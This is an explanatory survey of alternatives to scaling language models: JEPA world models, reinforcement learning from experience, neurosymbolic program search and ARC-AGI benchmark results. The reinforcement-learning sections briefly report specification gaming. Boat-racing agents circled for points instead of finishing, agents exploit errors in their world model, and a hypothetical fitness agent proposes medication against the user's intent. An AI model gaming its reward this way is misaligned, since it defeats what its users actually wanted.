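LeCun also has a mathematical argument against language models. They are autoregressive, which means that they generate one token at a time and treat each token as part of the input for the next. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then an answer of n tokens is right with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

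At e = 0.01, this gives 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun concludes in his slides that such models are "doomed" without a major redesign. In posts reproduced in *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he accepts that training can reduce e but says it can never remove the problem.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, finds the algebra correct and lists its assumptions: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and a model never recovers from an error. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

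Recovery makes the largest difference. Miranda proposes a rival model in which a system moves between being on track and off track. Suppose that a system that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability r at each step. Over a long answer, the chance of being on track then settles at

r / (r + e)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, that is about 95%, however long the answer is. The value of r is only an illustration. Miranda proposes an experiment to test which formula fits real systems but reports no results.

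An outside check helps even more. Suppose a program tests every step and rejects all wrong ones, and the model may make three attempts at each. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of failing, all three fail only one time in a million, and a task of 1,000 steps succeeds 99.9% of the time. A model that writes software and runs tests on it works somewhat like this. Models can also notice a mistake and go back during the long text they generate before they answer.

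This is probably why some of LeCun's 2024 slides are now out of date. They list reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use as weaknesses of language models. Transformer credits reinforcement learning on checkable tasks with much of the models' recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use.

The argument is stronger when nobody can check a step in time or undo it. A robot that knocks a glass off a table may detect its mistake at once, but the glass stays broken. A model that checks its own work will also miss any error that comes from a false assumption, because it uses the same assumption to check. Both problems are more common in everyday tasks than in mathematics. The formula is therefore a reasonable worry about any machine that acts, including the ones LeCun wants to build, though it is a weak objection to language models that write.

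### How a joint embedding predictive architecture learns

A network that predicts video pixel by pixel is penalized for every leaf it puts in the wrong place, although nobody could know where each leaf will be. When several futures are possible, a network that must produce one picture tends to produce a blur. LeCun's alternative, JEPA, lets the network leave out unpredictable details.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe how Meta trained its best-known version:

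1. Software cuts a video clip into small blocks and hides some of them.
2. An encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers called a representation.
3. Another encoder does the same for the complete clip, including the hidden blocks.
4. A smaller network, the predictor, receives the representation of the visible blocks and the positions of the hidden ones. It predicts what the encoder of the complete clip has produced for the hidden blocks.
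5. The training program measures the difference and adjusts the predictor and the encoder of the visible blocks to reduce it.

In symbols, the loss is

loss = |P(E(visible blocks), positions) − Ē(complete clip)|

E is the encoder that processes the visible blocks, Ē is the encoder that processes the whole clip, and P is the predictor. The bars stand for the sum of absolute differences over the hidden blocks only. If the clip shows a glass falling and the hidden blocks cover its last moments, a good prediction has to capture where the glass is and how it is moving, but can leave out the reflections in the glass.

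This loss can fall to zero without the network learning anything. If both encoders give every clip the same code, such as all zeros, the predictor only has to output that code every time. Researchers call this collapse. A network that predicts pixels cannot collapse this way, because its targets are fixed by the video.

V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse by updating its two encoders differently. Of the two, the training program adjusts only E to reduce the loss. It sets the parameters of Ē to a slowly moving average of E's, so the two encoders cannot simply converge on a trivial code. This works in practice, but LeCun admits in his slides on this family of methods that "we don't completely understand why it works!"

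Other methods prevent collapse directly. Contrastive training pushes apart the representations of things that do not belong together, but LeCun rejects it because it becomes very inefficient when representations are long. He prefers to penalize the representations. One set of penalties, called VICReg, requires each number in a representation to vary from clip to clip, so the network cannot output all zeros for every clip. It also requires different numbers to carry different information, so the network cannot fill the representation with copies of one fact.

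A later penalty, SIGReg, pushes the whole collection of representations towards a bell-shaped cloud that is equally wide in every direction. The loss of LeWorldModel, a JEPA that uses it, appears in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026):

loss = ‖P(E(o_now), a) − E(o_next)‖² + λR(E)

Here o_now and o_next are successive observations, a is the action taken between them, R is the SIGReg penalty and λ sets its weight. The penalty makes the slow-moving encoder unnecessary, so one encoder can represent both the present and the future.

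### Planning by trying out actions internally

A network can't learn from video alone what its own actions will do, because video doesn't record the commands that moved a hand or a motor. Assran and colleagues added actions in another stage of training. They froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, a transformer with about 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people had steered by remote control. Each action was seven numbers describing the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening. The recordings included failures, and the team used no rewards or task labels. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the representation of the next frame from the current representation and a possible action.

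A person gives the robot its task as a picture of the desired result. The system encodes that picture and the current camera image, then looks for the actions that minimise

|P(a_1 … a_T; z_now) − z_goal|

where z_now and z_goal are the two representations and a_1 to a_T are the actions. It generates hundreds of random candidates, predicts the outcome of each, and keeps those that end closest to the goal. It then generates new candidates that resemble the best ones and repeats the process several times. The robot carries out only the first action, takes a new picture and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control, and replanning at every step gives the system the chance to recover that the (1 − e)^n formula leaves out.

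Unlike V-JEPA 2-AC, LeCun's full proposal includes "guardrail" costs that rule out unsafe plans whatever the goal, and planning at several levels of detail. In his example, a man in his New York University office wants to be in Paris. At a high level, the plan is to get to an airport. At a lower level, it is to get a taxi, and at a still lower level, to go down to the street.

### What V-JEPA 2 achieved

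Meta trained the main encoder, which has about one billion parameters, on more than one million hours of internet video and one million images. The team then tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by imitating demonstrations and had trained on more than a million robot recordings. The figures are averages over the two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each laboratory.

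| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a target | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

With so few trials, a gap of ten points means little, but most of these gaps are much wider. Oddly, the robot succeeded more often at placing the box than at grasping it, even though the placing task includes grasping. For the placing tasks, the team supplied two intermediate pictures, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination, which may have helped.

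The team also tried planning with Cosmos, Nvidia's model for generating video. Cosmos took four minutes to plan each action and never placed a cup or a box successfully. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds, considered ten times as many candidate actions, and in the same laboratory placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 50%. Both systems planned only one action ahead. This supports LeCun's claim that predicting in an abstract space reduces the computation needed for planning, though Nvidia had not built Cosmos for planning and the team had to adapt it.

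The limitations matter as much for a household robot. The team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Predictions became less accurate when the model used its own output as the next input, so the compounding error LeCun describes also occurs in his own architecture. People also did part of the planning by supplying the intermediate pictures.

V-JEPA 2 is also a rough test of the argument about the four-year-old. It was trained on more than 60 times as many hours of video as a child is awake for in four years, and then had about three times as much practice as the teenage driver. It can move a cup, but it can't clear a dinner table, which LeCun says any ten-year-old learns to do in one go. A large volume of video is therefore not enough by itself. LeCun's supporters can reasonably blame the low resolution, the short clips (16 seconds at most) or the small network.

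A JEPA can also benefit from scaling. The team increased the number of videos elevenfold, enlarged the encoder from 300 million to one billion parameters, trained for longer and used sharper, longer clips. Together these changes raised average accuracy on six tests of recognising actions and objects by four points, to 88.2%. In a test of predicting what a cook will do one second later, the encoder's five best guesses included the right action 39.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for an earlier eight-billion-parameter system that used a language model. So a different training objective can beat a larger network on a suitable task.

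### AMI Labs and the JEPA results of 2026

LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* puts its valuation before the investment at $3.5 billion. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* notes that the company then had no product and no research result in its own name. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that it would start with fundamental research and would not release a product within three months the way an ordinary AI start-up might.

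AMI Labs has disclosed little since then. It planned to release open-source code, but ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch report from September, describes the company as secretive about its advances. AMI Labs does not seem to have released a model. In July its head of research, Pascale Fung, argued that JEPA has a structural advantage over world models that generate images, according to 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁*. The public evidence for this claim comes mostly from papers by LeCun, his academic collaborators and outsiders.

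In one of these papers, David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero prove that a JEPA will find the real causes behind its input under certain conditions. The theorem, described in Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), concerns LeJEPA, a version that uses SIGReg. If the hidden variables of a scene, such as positions and speeds, follow bell curves and the training data covers the possibilities evenly, LeJEPA recovers those variables up to a rotation. Plans made with the learned variables are then as good as plans made with the true ones.

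The researchers tested this on a simulated robot arm with two joints. They measured recovery of the true joint angles by R², which is 1 for a perfect match. R² was about 0.95 with data that covered all positions evenly, but never rose above 0.5 with data from an agent pursuing a goal. That is a problem outside the laboratory, because people and robots in a kitchen are nearly always pursuing goals. It is also a problem for combining LeCun's method with Silver's, since a reward-seeking agent produces the kind of data on which recovery was poor. In a stress test published the same week, LeCun's group found current models brittle.

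Planning has improved quickly. *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models* (Achituve, Dikstein and colleagues, 2026) modifies LeWorldModel so that the most useful information comes first in each representation. The modified version succeeded more often than the original while planning with shorter representations on average.

*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports the largest gain. The method trains a world model together with a network that proposes actions. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it raised success from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of physical contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. It also planned 32 times faster, but still failed on more than half of the long tasks.

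According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne*, LeCun and Balestriero made a bolder claim at the end of October. They say they have shown that a small model with good training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. If other researchers confirm this, it will be good evidence that text is an inefficient way to learn about physical situations. The small model still could not do most of what the language model does.

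### Learning from trial and error

In his slides, LeCun recommends abandoning reinforcement learning in favour of planning, because reinforcement learning needs "insane amounts of trials". He would keep it only for correcting the model when a plan does not produce the predicted result. Silver and Rich Sutton would make reinforcement learning the main source of intelligence.

They set out their case in an April 2025 paper on what they call the era of experience. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, they want agents to stop depending on human knowledge and to keep adapting to their surroundings for months or years. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* reports that they expect the data from such experience to exceed everything people have written. They argue that a system trained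 on human text is limited to what people already know, while an agent that tries things can find out what nobody has written down. One of their examples is AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematics system, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated about 100 million more by trial and error.

The basic rule for learning from experience is the temporal-difference update, which Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s. An agent keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward it can expect from situation s onwards. After each step it corrects the estimate:

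V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received and s′ is the new situation. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction. The part in square brackets is the surprise, the difference between what the agent now expects and what it expected a moment ago. Neuroscientists later found that dopamine cells in the brain signal something very similar.

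Suppose a robot earns one point for delivering a glass, and it values "glass near the edge of the table" at 0.8. If the glass falls and breaks, the reward is 0, and the value of "glass in pieces" is also 0. With a learning rate (α) of 0.1, the new estimate is 0.8 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.8) = 0.72. After enough accidents, the robot will avoid the edge, and then avoid situations that lead to it, without anyone giving it a rule about glasses. The method's weakness is that the robot has to break many glasses to learn this.

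### From AlphaZero to Dreamer 4

Silver's main precedent is AlphaZero, which his team at DeepMind presented in 2017. The team gave it the rules of chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) but no human games, and it learned by playing against itself. For each position, a neural network estimated which moves were promising and who would win, and a search used these estimates to explore possible continuations. Training adjusted the network to better predict the moves the search had chosen and the final result of the game. AlphaZero began with random moves, and after a few hours of training on thousands of specialised chips it could beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs.

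AlphaZero shows that a machine can surpass human ability without human examples, but not that it can do so from little experience, since it played about 44 million games to master chess. It also had advantages that a kitchen robot lacks. It could calculate the exact effect of every move and play as often as needed without risk, and every game ended in a clear result.

A learned world model, an idea that LeCun's and Silver's programmes share, could supply some of these advantages. Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in September 2025, learned to play the video game Minecraft without interacting with the game during training. A transformer first learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded play to predict what a player would see after each mouse movement or key press. The agent began by imitating the recorded players, then practised inside the transformer's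 predictions, where reinforcement learning strengthened the actions that the model predicted would earn a reward.

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft by learning only from recordings. The task takes more than 20,000 actions, and the agent succeeded in fewer than one in a hundred attempts. Most of the recordings did not need to include the players' commands, because about 100 hours with commands were enough for it to learn most of what actions do. V-JEPA 2 also learned mostly from watching video, with little data on actions. Dreamer 4 generates images, which LeCun advises against, so its success suggests that predicting abstract representations is not essential. Whether models that generate images learn physics is disputed. An agent that practices inside a model can also learn to exploit errors in the model, and what it learns that way will not work in the real world.

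Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to extend this kind of learning far beyond games. Silver says he wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers general knowledge without large collections of human data. Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5.1 billion, with no commercial product. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, according to *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind, InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company named six more cofounders in September, several of them from DeepMind.

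Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have cofounded a company, Oak Lab. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. This is a reason to doubt that Dreamer 4's method will be enough for a robot, because its model of the game stays fixed while the agent practises. Continual learning is difficult because neural networks tend to lose old skills as they acquire new ones. Sutton calls this problem "totally curable" with a training method that he and Javed have worked on.

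### Where the reward would come from

Transformer challenges the whole approach on the grounds that people often act in situations with no clear right move, where it is hard to say which action deserves a reward. A chess program can be rewarded for winning, but there is no comparable score for a child who fetches a broom after a glass breaks.

A badly chosen reward can also be worse than none. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course. They learned to go round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

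Silver and Sutton reply that the world is full of measurements that could serve as rewards, such as heart rate, exam results, costs and error rates. They propose that a neural network combine these measurements into a reward that suits the user's request. If a user wants to get fitter, for example, the agent's reward might depend on the user's resting heart rate, sleep and step count. If the user is unhappy with the result, their feedback changes how the network combines the measurements. A small amount of human judgement could then guide a large amount of independent learning.

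They add that earning even a simple reward can require many abilities if the environment is complex enough. *Reward Is Enough* (2021), by Silver, Sutton and two colleagues, had made the same argument using the example of a squirrel. A squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger must still recognise nuts, climb, remember where it buried its food and deal with rivals. If this is right, an AI would acquire common sense as a by-product of pursuing almost any goal in the real world.

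The squirrel is an imperfect example because evolution gave it a body, instincts and hunger before it learned anything. The proposal about measurements is more practical, but it covers only how to define a reward, not how to ensure that the agent does what the user meant. Heart medication lowers the resting heart rate, as exercise does. An agent that proposed medication to a healthy person who wanted to get fitter would lack the common sense that its experience was supposed to provide, and the user would have to notice the problem in time.

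A network trained on human writing may have an advantage here, because it has already learned much about what people usually want. Marblestone makes a similar point about safety, arguing that a system that learns only from its own rewards lacks this starting point. This favours combining the two methods, so that a language model supplies a first idea of what the user wants and trial and error teaches the agent what its actions do. Silver, by contrast, is betting that an agent can do without the human data.

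## The case for adding symbols and program search to neural networks

LeCun and Silver would change what a neural network learns from, but both expect to rely almost entirely on neural networks. Supporters of neurosymbolic systems think a network also needs a part that handles explicit symbols exactly, the way a computer program does. Few of them want to write millions of rules by hand, as Lenat's team did for Cyc. In most of their designs, the network generates ideas and the symbolic part combines and checks them.

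### Blue on red and red on blue

The main theoretical argument comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who published it with Zenon Pylyshyn in 1988 to criticize neural networks as a theory of the mind. It starts from two features of human thought.

Thought is productive, meaning that people can combine concepts they already have into an unlimited number of new thoughts. Skalse's example in *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* is the thought that there are no elephants on Jupiter, which most people have never considered but understand at once. Someone who knows 1,000 nouns and ten relations, such as "on" and "behind", can form about ten million thoughts like "the cup is on the table". Because one thought can also contain another, as in "Anna doubts that the cup is on the table", there is no limit to how many they can form.

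Thought is also systematic. Anyone who can think that a blue block is on a red block can think that a red block is on a blue one.

Fodor explained both features by proposing that the mind has a "language of thought", in which complex thoughts have a grammar. If the mind stores the first scene as ON(blue, red), it can swap the two parts to get ON(red, blue) without learning anything new. A neural network might instead store each scene as a pattern of activity in which no separate part stands for "blue". It could then learn one arrangement and fail on the other.

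Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that engineers could get a network to handle both scenes. They objected that this would be luck, because a different network could learn one without the other, which no normal person does. That is a strong objection to a theory of the human mind, but it matters less in engineering, where a network that reliably handles both scenes is good enough. Skalse finds the argument fairly persuasive but is suspicious of its strong conclusion.

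### Marcus's case for variables

Gary Marcus turned this into a claim about what networks can learn. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he considered a network trained to copy binary numbers from its input to its output, using only even numbers, which all end in 0. A person who has seen these examples and is then given 1111 answers 1111, but a simple network tends to output 1110. Each output unit has its own connections, so the last unit learns nothing from the other units' success at copying, and its training has taught it only to output 0. A person learns the rule "the output is x, whatever x is", in which x is a variable.

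Babies seem to learn such rules early. In a 1999 experiment, Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of syllables in patterns such as "ga ti ga". Afterwards the babies paid more attention to "wo fe fe", which broke the pattern, than to "wo fe wo", which kept it. They had not heard the test syllables during training, so they could not have relied on memory of particular sounds.

Marcus concludes that an intelligent system needs variables and rules that operate on them. It also needs structures that keep "red on blue" distinct from "blue on red", and separate records for individuals, so that it does not apply a fact about one chipped glass to every glass. He would combine these with neural networks and a large store of knowledge, which is why he and Lenat proposed connecting Cyc to a language model. (His evidence that language models lack world models is a separate argument.)

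The best reply is that transformers can learn something equivalent. Attention lets a transformer find a relevant earlier position and copy whatever is there. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described parts of transformers that complete repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, these parts make the model more likely to predict B next, even when the tokens are random. The position then works like a variable whose value is the token there.

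Two experiments by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni show how much a neural network's ability to combine familiar words in new ways depends on its training. In 2018 they taught recurrent networks, an older design, to follow commands such as "walk twice". The networks learned "jump" almost entirely by itself, and got only about 1% of combinations such as "jump twice" right. In 2023 the same researchers trained a small transformer on many artificial tasks. The meanings of the words changed from task to task, so memorising them didn't help and the network had to learn how to combine them. It became systematic, interpreting new combinations correctly about 80% of the time, as people did. But it was productive only within limits, because it still failed when the correct answer was longer than any in its training.

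Marcus was therefore right that simple networks have trouble with variables. The later results weaken his conclusion that engineers have to build variables in.

### How a program search solves a grid puzzle

Program synthesis avoids the problem by searching for a short program that fits a few examples, then running it on a new case. Skalse notes that such systems can learn to transform text from about five examples, and that Microsoft Excel uses the technique to fill in columns automatically.

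One puzzle uses a three-by-three grid with one blue square and eight black ones. In the first example, the blue square is at the top left in the input and at the bottom right in the output. In the second, it starts in the middle of the left column and again ends at the bottom right. The task is to say where the blue square should go if it starts at the top of the middle column.

Give the system four basic operations:

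- **Mirror** swaps left and right.
- **Rotate** turns the grid a quarter turn clockwise.
- **Drop** moves each coloured square to the bottom of its column.
- **Recolour** changes blue to red.

There are four programs with one step and 16 with two. The system runs all 20 on the first example, and five produce the correct output. It then tries those five on the second example.

| Program | Output for the first example | Output for the second example |
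|---|---|---|
| Mirror, then drop | bottom right | bottom right |
| Drop, then mirror | bottom right | bottom right |
| Rotate, then rotate | bottom right | middle right |
| Rotate, then drop | bottom right | bottom middle |
| Mirror, then rotate | bottom right | bottom middle |

Only the first two programs fit both examples. They always give the same result, and for the new grid they put the blue square at the bottom of the middle column.

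A person might reasonably guess that the square always goes to the bottom right corner. The system cannot express this rule because none of its operations refers to a corner. If someone added the operation "move to the bottom right corner", that single step would also fit both examples, and a system that favors short programs would choose it. Whoever selects the operations therefore supplies much of the knowledge, a smaller version of the problem Lenat's team had with Cyc.

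The search also grows explosively. With b operations there are b^k programs of k steps. For 150 operations and ten steps, that is

150^10 ≈ 5.8 × 10^21

A computer that tested a million programs a second would need about 180 million years to try them all.

### Chollet's proposal at Ndea

François Chollet, a former Google researcher, wants a neural network to guide the program search. He thinks networks are good at recognising what something resembles and programs are good at exact procedures. The network would predict from the examples which operations are likely to help, so the system would not have to try them all. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the company Ndea in early 2025 to develop the idea.

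Suppose the network can narrow the 150 operations to five at each of the ten steps. That leaves 5^10 programs, or about ten million, which the same computer could test in ten seconds. But the search will miss the solution if the network discards an operation it needs. If each shortlist has an independent 95% chance of including the right operation, all ten will include it only about 60% of the time. Longer shortlists would omit the right operation less often, but the search would take longer.

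Chollet also wants the system to save useful pieces of programs and reuse them. If it had already stored the two halves of a ten-step program as single operations, the program would take only two steps, leaving about 23,000 candidates to test (152^2). Learning would then speed up later searches, as experience also seems to do for people. Deciding which pieces to keep is difficult, however, because each addition to the library also gives the search more options to try at each step.

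Ndea has not yet shown that its version works. It has no entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, but this may mean little because Chollet and Knoop also founded ARC Prize.

### What AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof did

The most successful hybrids have been in mathematics. *Solving Olympiad Geometry without Human Demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry. AlphaGeometry's symbolic part applies rules of geometry and algebra to a diagram until it proves the theorem or finds nothing new. Its neural part, a language model, suggests additions to the diagram.

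A simple example is the theorem that a triangle with two equal sides, AB and AC, has equal angles at B and C. The language model adds the midpoint D of BC to the diagram. The symbolic part then finds that triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal. Choosing D is the creative step, because there are unlimited possible additions to a diagram and most are useless.

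The team trained the language model without human-written proofs. The symbolic part generated random diagrams and worked out what followed from them, producing about 100 million synthetic theorems with proofs. About nine million of these proofs used a point that was not in the theorem's statement, and the language model learned from them which additions help.

On 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaGeometry's symbolic part solved 14 by itself and 18 with handwritten advice on what to add. With the language model it solved 25, while the average gold medallist would have solved 25.9. OpenAI's GPT-4, working only in ordinary language, solved none. So both halves of AlphaGeometry contributed to its results, at least compared with the language models of the time.

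DeepMind's AlphaProof covers more of mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. A neural network suggests steps and estimates how promising each unfinished proof is, a search explores the alternatives, and Lean rejects any invalid step. Reinforcement learning then makes the network more likely to repeat the choices that led to complete proofs. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates many variations and trains on them before returning to the original.

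At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A new version of AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. People had first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some problems, while the contestants had nine hours for all six.

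A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They wrote their proofs in English within the contestants' time limit and did not use a formal checker. A symbolic engine is therefore unnecessary at this level, though it still helps because nobody needs to look for errors in a proof that Lean has accepted.

Formal checking helps much less with common sense, because a computer can rarely check the answer. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) made this objection to language models that take extra time to reason, and it applies equally to AlphaProof.

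### Unreasonable Labs and new concepts

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, wants symbols for a different reason. He told the publication Transformer that a language model is like a very dense net, and that more data and parameters make it denser but always leave some small holes. He thinks people keep revising a graph of concepts in their heads, and that our ancestors arrived at ideas such as number and entropy this way. A language model's parameters stay fixed after training, so he thinks it can only recombine what it has already stored.

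Cao's company, Unreasonable Labs, raised $13.5 million in March 2026 to build a neurosymbolic system that proposes scientific hypotheses and experiments. In a demonstration, an engineer asked it to design a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, properties that rarely occur together. The company says the system suggested a layered lattice covered in scales, like a butterfly's wing, and that the design worked.

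Transformer's reporter and her editor doubted that this needed a new kind of AI. They each gave the problem to an ordinary language model, Claude Opus 4.8. The model produced files for a similar design that looked passable to them, though neither is an engineer. Scientists had also published papers on lattices inspired by butterfly wings for decades, so the idea was probably in the model's training text.

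Cao's theoretical argument has a gap as well. A system with fixed parameters can still define a new term in its notes and use it in later reasoning, just as a computer can run new programs without new hardware. The system's lack of continual learning is a good reason to give it better memory, but it doesn't show that the memory has to be a graph of symbols.

### Very small networks on the ARC-AGI puzzles

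Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, like the example above but usually harder, and the solver must work out the output for a new input. Solving them requires ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, but no facts about glass or milk. The puzzles therefore test one part of common sense, coping with an unfamiliar situation, but almost none of the everyday knowledge it includes.

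People find the puzzles fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who took the private test for the original set, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%. Two to ten members of the public tried each puzzle in the harder ARC-AGI-2, and at least two of them solved it. So people can solve the puzzles without training, although a typical person may still miss some.

In 2025 two tiny networks did surprisingly well. One of them, Sapient Intelligence's Hierarchical Reasoning Model, has 27 million parameters split between a fast module and a slow one. Sapient compares these modules to levels of processing in the brain. The model scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 in ARC Prize's own test and 2.0% on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's far larger o3 scored only 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025.

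The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau at Samsung, is smaller still, with seven million parameters in a single two-layer network. It stores a draft answer and a set of working numbers. The network updates the working numbers six times, revises the draft, and repeats this cycle many times. She reports that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's R1, a language model nearly 100,000 times larger, had scored 1.3% on ARC-AGI-2. The paper won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards.

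Later analyses found that the brain-like design contributed little to these results. In August 2025 ARC Prize replaced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, and the transformer did nearly as well. Repeatedly revising the answer mattered much more, with a single extra round adding about 13 percentage points on the public puzzles. Most of the model's useful learning also came from the example pairs in the puzzles it was tested on. Trained only on those pairs, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full method.

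Roye-Azar and colleagues found something similar for Jolicoeur-Martineau's network in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025). Voting among 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle added about 11 points. The network also receives a label that identifies each puzzle, and it solved none without the correct label. It therefore cannot solve an unfamiliar puzzle until someone trains it on that puzzle's examples.

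These networks are good evidence that repeated computation can replace size on a narrow task, but they don't support Marcus's proposal, since neither contains explicit rules or variables. *LoopViT* (Shu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to an image-processing transformer, reusing one block of layers many times, which adds reasoning steps without adding parameters.

Mainstream models may already use looping. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, reports that OpenAI used it in part of GPT-6 Astra, its strongest released model. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited its use so that people could still read the model's reasoning. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, considers looping in Astra highly likely but unconfirmed, and attributes most of the model's success to better training methods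 and data. He also explains that running 22 blocks twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different blocks once. Looping mainly saves memory, because the model stores half as many blocks.

### Hybrids and language models on ARC-AGI-2

Program search did better than tiny networks once language models could write the candidate programs. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt solved 43% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by having a language model write and refine thousands of programs for each one, then using the examples to select among them. His method has the same basic structure as Chollet's proposal, but the language model was already trained on ordinary code and did not need a special set of operations.

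The table lists ARC-AGI-2 scores from that point on. The Tiny Recursive Model's developer reported its score, and OpenAI reported the score for GPT-6 Astra.

| System | Date | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | May 2025 | language model | 3.0% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | June 2025 | small recursive network | 2.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 2025 | small recursive network | 7.8% |
| Eric Pang's system | September 2025 | language model that builds up a library of programs | 26.0% |
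| Jeremy Berman's system | September 2025 | language model that revises instructions in English | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | language model | 37.6% |
| Poetiq's system | December 2025 | added procedure that refines Gemini 3 Pro's answers | 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | language model | 95.0% |

Pang and Berman both used xAI's Grok 4, which scored about 16% without their methods. Gemini 3 Pro alone scored about 31%, so Poetiq's procedure added roughly 23 points. ARC Prize also ran a competition with tight limits on computing. The best entry scored 24% and cost $0.20 per puzzle, compared with $2.20 for Opus 4.5.

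At each stage, a hand-built search around a language model beat the model alone, and a later model did better without it. This fits Sutton's bitter lesson, but the hybrids were still useful because they showed months in advance what a better search could achieve.

Berman's result also complicates the case for formal programs. His earlier system had evolved Python code and reached 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1. For ARC-AGI-2 he switched to English instructions, which the language model carried out, and scored slightly higher than Pang's library of programs. English is a system of symbols too, but a computer can't execute it exactly. That looseness may make it better for describing some puzzles, since a phrase such as "the odd one out" is easy to write in English but hard to define in code.

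### The games of ARC-AGI-3

The newest set, *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026), replaces puzzles with games. The agent gets no instructions, so it must explore and work out the goal for itself. People can solve all of the games, but language models' first scores were close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

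A few months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported far higher scores. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness that uses OpenAI's own method of managing context, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

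The gap between the harnesses comes more from memory than from reasoning. At its "low" reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5% on the standard harness and 98.0% on the one that preserves its memory. At its highest setting, with memory preserved, it also needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in their use of actions.

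That is strong evidence against the claim that systems of this kind cannot learn an unfamiliar situation from little experience. But ARC Prize does not consider Astra to be AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same state always has the same effect, none of which is true of a kitchen.

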